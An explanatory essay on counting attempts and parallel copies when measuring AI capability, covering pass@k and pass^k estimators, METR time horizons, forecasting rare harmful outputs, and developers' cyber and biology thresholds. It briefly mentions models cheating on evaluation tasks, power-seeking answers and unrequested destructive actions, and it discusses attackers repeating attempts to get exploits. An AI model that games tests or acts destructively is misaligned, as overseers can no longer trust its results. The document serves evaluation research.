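# Do repeated attempts and parallel copies count as AI capability?

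## Samples, runs, copies and thresholds

Developers, governments and forecasters describe an AI model by what it can do, such as write a working program, settle an insurance claim or break into a computer network. But a trained model is a file that a computer can run once or a million times, one at a time or in parallel copies, and its success at a hard task often depends on how many runs the tester counts. There is no common rule for how many to count.

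The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The model can therefore take over a small company network like this one if it is given ten attempts, but would probably fail if it were given only one.

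### Weights, copies, attempts and products

People use "the model" to mean several different things. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and using them does not change them. A copy is one running instance of those weights, with its own working text, which consists of the task, what the copy has written so far, and the results of any tools it has used. An attempt is one run at a task from start to final answer. Engineers at Anthropic call this a trial, while other authors call it a sample, rollout or trajectory. A product is what a company builds around the weights. It may call one copy once per request, or start a dozen copies, compare their answers and show the customer only one answer.

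AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved version with different weights), which finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the difference from the earlier result is more than luck, it reflects a change in the model. Giving a model ten attempts instead of one doesn't change its weights, and people disagree about whether it changes what the model "can do".

Copies that run in parallel don't necessarily work together. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and requests for system access. They ran attempts in parallel to save time, but each attempt had its own conversation and fresh database. One copy making 20 attempts in a row, with nothing carried over between them, would have produced the same statistics more slowly.

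Attempts differ because language models generate text by random sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One unusual draw near the start can change everything after it. The effect is larger in tasks with many turns and tools, because an early mistake changes the situation the copy faces later.

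Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's samples vary. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one mid-sized version, it was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because only one of the hundred has to be right and more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. So a one-attempt score and a hundred-attempt score for the same weights may come from different temperatures.

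Some of the variation comes from outside the model. In Li and colleagues' office tasks, a second language model plays the customer and words its replies differently each time. The computers running the tests also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, between the machines with the most and the least resources.

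### Four ways to use many copies

Suppose a tester has a million tokens to use on one problem. The simplest option is a single long attempt, in which the model can draw on all its earlier steps, drop bad ideas and repair mistakes. Xie and Lian (2026) describe three drawbacks in *Adaptive parallel reasoning*: the wait grows with the length of the text, the text may become too long for the model to handle well, and abandoned lines of thought accumulate and distract the model.

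The tester can instead run ten independent attempts of 100,000 tokens each at once and use a checker, such as a set of unit tests that run the program, to pick out a success. This takes about a tenth of the time. But nothing learned in one attempt carries over to the others, much of the work is duplicated, and none of the ten can solve a problem that needs 300,000 tokens of consecutive work. The method suits problems that a copy occasionally solves through a lucky start and whose solutions are easy to recognise.

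Often there is no checker. The tester can then submit the most common answer, or have a second model score the attempts and submit the highest-scoring one. The attempts are still isolated from one another, which is a drawback compared with one long attempt, and the tester may also choose a wrong answer when a right one is available. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 50%, adding attempts makes the most common answer more likely to be wrong. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tried up to 128 attempts per problem. On some problems accuracy fell towards zero as attempts were added, though over whole test sets the gains on other problems usually outweighed these losses.

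When copies divide the labour, each works on one part of the task and a last step joins the results. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, sets the waiting time. Five copies writing 10,000 tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 50,000 but take about as long as one of 10,000. Dividing the work saves no time when each part needs the result of the one before, as in many proofs. Every part must also succeed, whereas one success in ten attempts at the same task is enough. If five parts each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all five succeed only 59% of the time. A single long attempt has to get the same parts right, but the model can detect an error in part two while working on part four.

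Copies can also communicate while they work. Xie and Lian describe GroupThink, a method in which parallel threads see each other's text token by token and change course midway, and Hogwild! Inference, in which threads share a memory and divide the work without a fixed procedure. This is the parallel arrangement most like one long attempt, since a discovery in one thread can redirect the rest. However, reading and coordinating take extra computation, and mistakes can spread as easily as discoveries. Researchers still disagree about whether communicating copies solve problems that one copy could not solve with more time, or only finish sooner.

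### Counting successes

The simplest score is pass@1, the average share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Testers usually run several attempts per task to make the estimate less noisy. If c of n attempts succeed, the task contributes c/n to the average.

pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Say each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

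1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of ten attempts (k = 10) succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The model can achieve that success rate if a person or program can recognise a correct attempt.

Customer service requires consistent success, because a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by other runs that succeed. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all of k attempts. For a single task, this is p^k, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. They tested GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on simulated retail requests. It solved about 61% in one attempt and only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports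 the second result as "25% pass@8", which cannot be right, because pass@8 cannot be lower than the success rate for one attempt.

Best-of-n is a procedure in which a model makes n attempts and submits the one picked by a selection rule. Chen and colleagues showed that the results depend heavily on the rule. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when it submitted the attempt to which it gave the highest average probability per token, and 77.5% when unit tests were used to select the attempt. The 77.5% is also the model's pass@100, because pass@k is the best-of-n result when the selection rule makes no mistakes. It is therefore an upper limit, and an autocomplete tool that has to show the programmer one suggestion and has no tests to run will fall short of it.

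Nobody knows p, so pass@k has to be estimated from a limited number of attempts. The obvious way is to put the observed success rate into the formula. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts and 2 succeed. The observed rate is 0.1, and the "plug-in" estimate of pass@10 is again 65%. Chen and colleagues use a different estimator. Make n attempts, count the c successes, and ask what share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from those n, contains at least one success:

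1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 20, c = 2 and k = 10 there are 184,756 possible groups of ten, and 43,758 of them contain no success. The estimate is 76%.

The gap of eleven points comes from how the two methods draw their ten attempts. The plug-in formula in effect draws from the pool of 20 with replacement, so it can pick the same failure several times. The Codex estimator draws ten different attempts, as a user who makes ten attempts would. The 76% figure is still only an estimate. If p really is 0.1, the true figure is 65%, and a batch of 20 attempts will sometimes contain no successes, sometimes one, and sometimes three or more. Averaged over all possible batches, the Codex estimator gives exactly 65%, while the plug-in method gives about 57%. Chen and colleagues found that this shortfall shrinks as n grows but does not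 fully close even when n is more than five times k, so a laboratory that makes more attempts per task can appear to have the better model.

The same care applies to pass^k, which is estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k) for c successes in n attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with 8 successes in 10 attempts, where pass@8 is 100% and pass^8 is 2.2%, and interprets the second figure as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row are well served. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one task. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The estimator is right on average over many batches of attempts but can be far off for any one batch.

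How much these choices matter for comparing models can be seen in the results of Li and colleagues:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved 20 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 54 | 38 |

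On a single attempt OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are almost level. Over 20 attempts Kimi-K3 finds a solution to nearly every task and Astra misses more than a quarter of them, yet Astra is far likelier to do the same task correctly every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Kimi-K3, beats Claude Opus 5 on pass@20 and is nowhere near it on pass^20. (The pass^20 column uses the plug-in method, which errs upwards here. Li and colleagues chose it because the unbiased estimator gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. The plain count of tasks solved 20 times in 20 would put Astra at 45.6% and Kimi-K3 at 13.4%.)

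Astra always solves some tasks and never solves others, while Kimi-K3 solves most tasks some of the time. Because success rates can vary this much between tasks, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies only to individual tasks, not to a benchmark average. With Astra's average of 58.3% and k = 20, the formula would predict a pass@20 of almost 100%, but the measured figure is 71%.

All of these calculations also assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly for the estimators. Test environments can be reset, but a bank cannot un-send a payment, and a defender who notices one break-in will watch for the next. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so three successes in ten attempts there do not imply the same success rate against a company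 that monitors its network.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a consequence when a system reaches it. In a developer's safety framework, the consequence may be stricter security or a delayed release. In a law, it can be a duty to test or report. In a forecasting question, reaching the threshold settles who was right and the date it was reached. In each case, people agree beforehand on what would count as reaching the level so that they do not have to argue about it later under pressure.

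That only works if the threshold specifies how to count attempts. An imaginary threshold might read "able to take over a small company network without human help". If this means succeeding in at least half of single attempts, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, with 3 successes in 10, fails, and the newer one, with 6 in 10, passes. If one success in five attempts is enough, the first checkpoint has a 92% chance of passing by the Codex estimator, and the threshold is crossed one model version earlier. Ten attempts also provide little evidence for either verdict, since luck alone could produce the difference between 3 and 6 successes.

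It also matters whether the threshold applies to a product or to weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can limit how many attempts a customer makes, but once the weights are public, anyone can make as many as they can pay for. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi-K3 on "The Last Ones" and other tasks shortly before the planned public release of its weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they judged it well below the strongest recent models. The number of attempts the evaluators allowed does not limit how many users will make after such a release.

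The word "capable" does not settle whether repeated attempts count. Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity for it, even a latent one, and they accept as proof any technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". Evaluators call the search for such techniques elicitation. A thousand attempts with a checker could be described as harnessing a latent capability, because the model's weights produced the winning answer, or as adding a new one, because the checker picked that answer out from the 999 others the model produced.

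There are four main views on what a threshold should count. The first counts only what a single copy can do in a single attempt. *Beyond pass@1* describes the "time horizon" of the research organisation METR in this way, as the length of task at which a model's pass@1 drops to 50%. The second view counts anything that repeated attempts can achieve, because someone who wants to do harm may need only one success. The third holds that a capability exists only at a stated budget of attempts, computation, money or time, so a claim without one is incomplete. The fourth counts the combined work of all the copies a developer can run, because their total output is what speeds up research or does damage.

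## The view that one copy's single attempt is the measure

Most people who use an AI model make one request and act on what comes back. A programmer who asks for a bug fix gets one patch, and a customer who asks for a refund gets one decision. The first of the four views measures capability under these conditions, so a model can do a task if one copy, started once, will probably complete it.

One advantage of this standard is that users don't need a way to pick the good answer out of many bad ones, although a tester still has to grade the attempt. The standard also separates a model's quality from the money spent on running it. In Li and colleagues' office tasks, the small Qwen3.8-27B trails Claude Opus 5 on one attempt but leads it when each gets twenty. If a developer published a twenty-attempt score next to a rival's single-attempt score, the comparison would mostly reflect the developer's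 budget. Giving every model twenty attempts would be fair too, but the tester would have to justify choosing twenty, since the ranking can depend on the number of attempts.

OpenAI measures single-attempt success in one of its two tests for "High" cyber capability, the level at which a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The test, CVE-Bench, asks a model to find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports pass@1, averaged over three attempts, because consistency affects both the cost of finding a weakness and whether an attacker could escape detection systems that look for large-scale attempts. The second reason is a good answer to the argument that an attacker needs only one success, because each failed attempt on a live target may alert the defender. On ExploitBench, however, which tests whether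 models can turn known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, OpenAI pools the progress from five attempts at each flaw.

A tester who worries about rare successes can also keep the single attempt as the measure and lower the success rate required to pass. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes such a method, used by Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. Irregular computes the share of attempts that succeed at each difficulty level and finds the level where that share drops to a preset rate, such as 10%. Counting only whether a model ever succeeds would lose much of this information. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard "Atomic" challenges at least once, but on the evasion challenges both succeeded in only a little over half of their attempts.

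### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure built on single attempts is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at that success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon usually finishes a four-hour task much faster than a person would.

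METR first assigns each task a length. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and uses the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where it has no usable time. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as guessing which of four files contains a password, take a person a few seconds, and others take eight hours or more.

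Each model then attempts each task about eight separate times, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. The model's score for a task is the share of its runs that succeed, as in pass@1. METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's current results page, reports six runs per task.

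METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate p from the length t of a task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The fit chooses two numbers for each model, h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

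h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These imply a shallow slope, with a β of about 0.58. Tasks have to be almost eleven times shorter for the predicted success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

Both figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 4 hours 49 minutes runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also fits easy and hard tasks together with a curve that has a single slope. One reason its note gives for not using a more flexible curve is that the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought". A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted every Claude Opus 4.6 run at a task shorter than 15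 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to turn failures into successes.

The measure is more dependable for comparing models across years. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and an error of a factor of two at either end hardly changes that trend. The comparison with people is less even, because failures count against the models but not against the humans. Of 558 timed human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR used only the successful times because its pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. Kwa and colleagues think that excluding the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates the models' horizons.

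METR also doesn't count work as long if it splits easily into parts. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", since many people or many copies could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much a thousand copies could do in a day, and METR doesn't present it as one.

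METR also doesn't claim that a single run shows everything a model can do. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound. They list greater use of inference compute as future work, and note that best-of-n selection had substantially improved results on some of the same tasks. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the task, so several more attempts would often still have been cheaper than a person. The researchers did try to give each run enough tokens, since too low a limit would understate a model's ability. All the models did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the maximum token budget.

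### What three attempts would change

Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of success on every task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any success. It would then succeed 75% of the time with two attempts and 87.5% with three, so three attempts would take it past 80% on these tasks. With one attempt, it reaches 80% only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. On METR's fitted curve, its 80% horizon with three attempts would be about 8 hours 40 minutes, because a 41.5% success rate per attempt is enough to give 80% in three.

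Even the rise from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes equals 3.4 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled about every 204 days between 2019 and 2025, so two extra attempts would equal almost two years of progress. Models would then reach a safety threshold based on the 80% horizon almost two years earlier if testers allowed three attempts instead of one.

The calculation fails because 50% is an average over many tasks, and a model has an even chance of success on few of them. According to METR, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, one attempt per task solves 50% of the tasks overall. Three attempts per task solve 87.5% of the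 mixed tasks, which raises the total to 62.5%. More attempts could not raise it above about 67%, because GPT-5 always fails on the remaining third.

One fit in METR's analysis of its modelling choices drops the assumption of independence. It gives each task its own success rate, which varies around the curve with a tenth of the maximum possible variance. At an average success rate of 50%, three attempts would then have about an 84% chance of at least one success, still above the 80% mark. But in the worked example for GPT-5, the variance is about two-thirds of the maximum, so even 84% is too optimistic for that model.

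Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar split on the 34 tasks that METR has made public. It solved 28 of them in every run. Of the other six, it solved three in 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs and never solved the remaining three. Repeated runs did not help with those three, but a better model helped with two of them. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 solved one in 83% of its runs and the other in every run.

But a string of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each run will fail all eight runs about two times in three. If all the tasks GPT-5 never solved were like this, three attempts would add only about 5 points to its total, but a hundred attempts would solve nearly all of them. METR's results are therefore strong evidence against large gains from three attempts, but much weaker evidence against large gains from hundreds.

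### When every attempt has to succeed

The uneven spread of difficulty also limits how much a model's score falls when all its attempts must succeed. If a model had a 50% chance of solving every task, it would succeed three times out of three on only 12.5% of them. With the GPT-5 pattern the figure is 37.5%, because the model always solves a third of the tasks. For a model like this, a single-attempt score of 50% is only 12.5 points from both the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts and the share solved all three times, which supports using one attempt as the measure. A single attempt is a worse guide to a model like Kimi-K3, which solved nearly all of the office tasks at least once but few of them every time.

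This is why some people who care about ordinary use prefer pass^k, the stricter measure that Yao and colleagues proposed for customer service. Measuring it takes several attempts, but it gives no credit for succeeding on a retry. It also distinguishes between models that a single-attempt average would rate equally. Suppose one model always handles two-thirds of the kinds of refund request and never handles the rest, while another handles every kind two-thirds of the time. A company could use the first model by sending the remaining kinds of request to its staff, but with the second it would have to check every case.

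An 80% success rate is also well below what many jobs need. According to METR's note, some tasks where mistakes are serious and results are hard to verify are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. At 98%, a model that handles 35 such tasks still has about a 50% chance of getting at least one wrong, if its errors are independent.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because its tests could not support one. According to its note, measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

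### Products that run several copies

The main objection to measuring capability by one copy's single attempt is that customers increasingly buy products that run several copies on the same task. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro as products of this kind. It also says that Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro perform better and more reliably than the single-copy versions of the same models.

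Other products divide the work. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead copy hands parts of a question to other copies. This arrangement outperformed a single copy of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such systems to the extra tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's "ultra mode" passes work to subagents in a similar way, according to the trade publication R&D World.

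METR itself has measured a model with this kind of help. It ran OpenAI's o1 in a program called Triframe, which asked the model for six possible next actions at each step, had it score each one twice, and carried out the one with the highest average score. METR counted the whole process as one run, so a single attempt at the task included a best-of-six selection at every step.

If a product is stronger than the single copy inside it, a safety test of that copy may miss some of what the product can do. OpenAI assigns GPT-5.6's risk levels to the three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna. Before the release, METR (2026) tested Sol in a standard agent program that alternates between reasoning and actions, and its report does not mention ultra mode. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts where the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count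 as successes. It regards neither figure as robust. With that much uncertainty, any gain from running several copies would be hard to detect.

OpenAI did use parallel work in its test for "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. The test, VulnLMP, gives the model a research program that can pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days, against widely used software such as web browsers. Sol found credible weaknesses but produced no complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the main limit was the model's judgement about which leads to develop and how, not the breadth of its search. If so, more copies searching in the same way would probably not have changed the verdict. The result does not carry over to other risks, such as automated AI research, where the limits may differ.

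Supporters of the single-attempt view can reply that the right unit is the user's request. One question to Grok 4 Heavy then counts as one attempt, however many copies work on it, because the product chooses the answer and the customer doesn't need a way to check the candidates. Each score then describes a model running in a particular mode, so a company that sells three modes has to test all three. This approach works badly for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads them can build a parallel mode that the developer never tested.

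They can also compare systems at equal compute, testing a mode that runs several copies against one copy given the same total number of tokens. OpenAI already plots pass@1 on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, against the number of tokens the model writes. For Claude Research, the fair comparison would be a single copy of Claude Opus 4 with 3.75 times its usual tokens. But Epoch AI argued in 2025 that models could not yet handle that many tokens well in a single text, so extra copies may have been the only way to use those tokens.

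Counting requests still matches ordinary use, but it lets a company raise its score by paying for more copies. Counting compute removes that advantage, but even a single attempt then needs a stated compute budget, because one copy can think for a minute or a day.

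## The view that anything repeated attempts can reach counts

On this view, a model has a capability if repeated attempts will reach it, even when each attempt will probably fail. People who test models for dangerous capabilities usually have in mind a user who will not stop after one failure. Someone who wants an exploit, a program that takes control of a computer through a flaw in its software, can run a model against a private copy of that software all night and discard the failures. They can easily check each attempt by seeing whether it gives them control of the machine. One success is enough, since the attacker can copy the exploit and use it against everyone who runs the same software.

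### Looking for the ceiling

A tester who accepts this argument tries to find the most a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several standard techniques for this, including generating several responses and choosing the best one, improving prompts, providing outside tools, and having groups of copies criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. METR says in its elicitation guidelines that a developer who is sure nobody can steal the weights still has to worry about users, who will try many approaches if the model is widely available.

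OpenAI uses both standards. In an August update on GPT-5.6, it said that it tests for disallowed content at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most use happens there, but tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts each refusal in its biological tests as a correct answer, because refusals can hide a model's knowledge. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. The higher score is deliberately generous, since Astra may have refused some questions it would have got wrong.

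Attackers may also be able to make more attempts than the tester. At a 5% success rate, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, while an attacker who makes fifty has about a 92% chance. The tester can make more attempts, which soon becomes expensive, or use a small test to estimate the results of a much larger number of attempts.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

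The same problem arises when millions of people use a model, even if none of them makes many attempts. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a billion queries will produce about a thousand. A typical test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, so it will probably miss the behaviour.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such events. A query that gets a safe response today may get a harmful one in one sample out of a thousand. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a harmful response, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the chance of one particular response from the model's token probabilities. Most of the risk lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast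 how high the worst query's probability will be when there are many more queries.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10^3 chance. When the group becomes ten times rarer, the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold step lowers the exponent by the same proportion, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour, though the tester never saw a probability that high.

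In mathematical terms, let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B log n,

where A and B are constants. This is a straight line when plotted against log n. They fit it to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

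They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest few. Underestimates matter most because they give a developer false confidence.

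Most of these tests used the calculated probability of one exact response, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion is an increase of six. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their queries in response to what the model does.

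### Forecasting many attempts at the same task

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens over many different queries. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied a different problem, in which an attacker keeps returning to one task. The Codex estimator needs at least k attempts per task, so it cannot give pass@1,000 from 20 attempts. Researchers usually plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through the points. Kazdan and colleagues found that such lines often predicted success on more than 100% of tasks. One reason is that the points all come from the same attempts and so share the same errors. Another is that the true curve may become straight only at values of k larger than the tester observed.

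Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each task, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, the average success rate is 10% and pass@k is k / (k + 9), so ten attempts would solve 53% of the tasks and a hundred would solve 92%. If every task had a success rate of exactly 10%, the figures would be 65% and almost 100%. The hardest tasks account for the difference, so the researchers also devote most of their attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes.

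Kazdan and colleagues tested their forecasts on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests that models should refuse, comparing each forecast with the results of 10,000 real attempts per task. Their forecasts were closer than those of the older methods across the models and datasets. However, their method assumes that every task has some chance of success, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. The method can be used to estimate how many attempts a success would take, but not to show that a model cannot do something. With 10,000 attempts per task, they also could not measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

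The argument from scale is strongest when a response does harm wherever it occurs, as when a model working for an ordinary customer takes a destructive action that nobody asked for. Jones and colleagues also forecast such behaviour, by testing whether different developer instructions led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge. A billion public queries come from many people rather than one attacker, and someone who receives correct instructions by chance can do harm with them only if they want them and recognise that they are correct.

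### How many attempts developers count

In a 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recorded how each used parallel attempts in its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used them, but they ran different numbers of attempts. The institute found no mention of parallel attempts from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no dangerous-capability tests from xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

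The table combines those 2025 entries with more recent ones. The figures for OpenAI's newer tests come from the Astra system card. Those for Anthropic come from *Cybench*, a web summary of Claude results on a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. Anthropic runs 35 of them.

| Developer and test | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking challenges | 2025 | Success in any of 30 attempts |
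| Anthropic, long-form virology | 2025 | Success in any of 5 |
| OpenAI, hacking challenges | 2025 | Success in any of 12 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | 2025 | Often a single attempt |
| OpenAI, multiple-choice biology | 2025 | The most common of 32 answers |
| Anthropic, Cybench | To 2026 | Average over 10 or 30 single attempts |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | 2026 | Combined progress from 5 attempts |
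| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 2026 | Both a single attempt and any of 4 |

These differences can be larger than the differences between models. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge in one attempt, it has a 46% chance over 12 attempts and a 79% chance over 30. The same model would therefore look more dangerous under Anthropic's 2025 rule than under OpenAI's.

The choice of k is mostly unexplained. OpenAI justifies the five attempts on ExploitBench by citing the benchmark's intended scoring, under which a single attempt that achieves full control earns full credit for that flaw. This explains where the number came from, but not why five attempts would be realistic for an attacker. OpenAI gives no reason for the four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. It does count the tokens used across all four, so readers can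 see how much compute the extra attempts took.

On SRE-Bench, the number of attempts allowed mattered less than the choice of model. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an overview of the release, Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, so Astra did much better with one attempt than Sol did with four. On Cybench, the number of attempts no longer matters for the strongest models, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both average 100% on a single attempt. OpenAI has stopped using its own hacking challenges and CVE-Bench because its models had become too good for them.

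How successes are counted still makes a large difference on harder tests. Irregular, which also tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. Counting tasks solved at least once can also mislead, because the total depends on the rarest successes and a little luck on one or two tasks can put a weaker model ahead. Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 Atomic challenges, whereas the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier solved all 22.

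### What the thresholds specify

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal. In these definitions, OpenAI specifies the targets and the amount of human help, but not the number of attempts, the success rate, the budget or the attacker.

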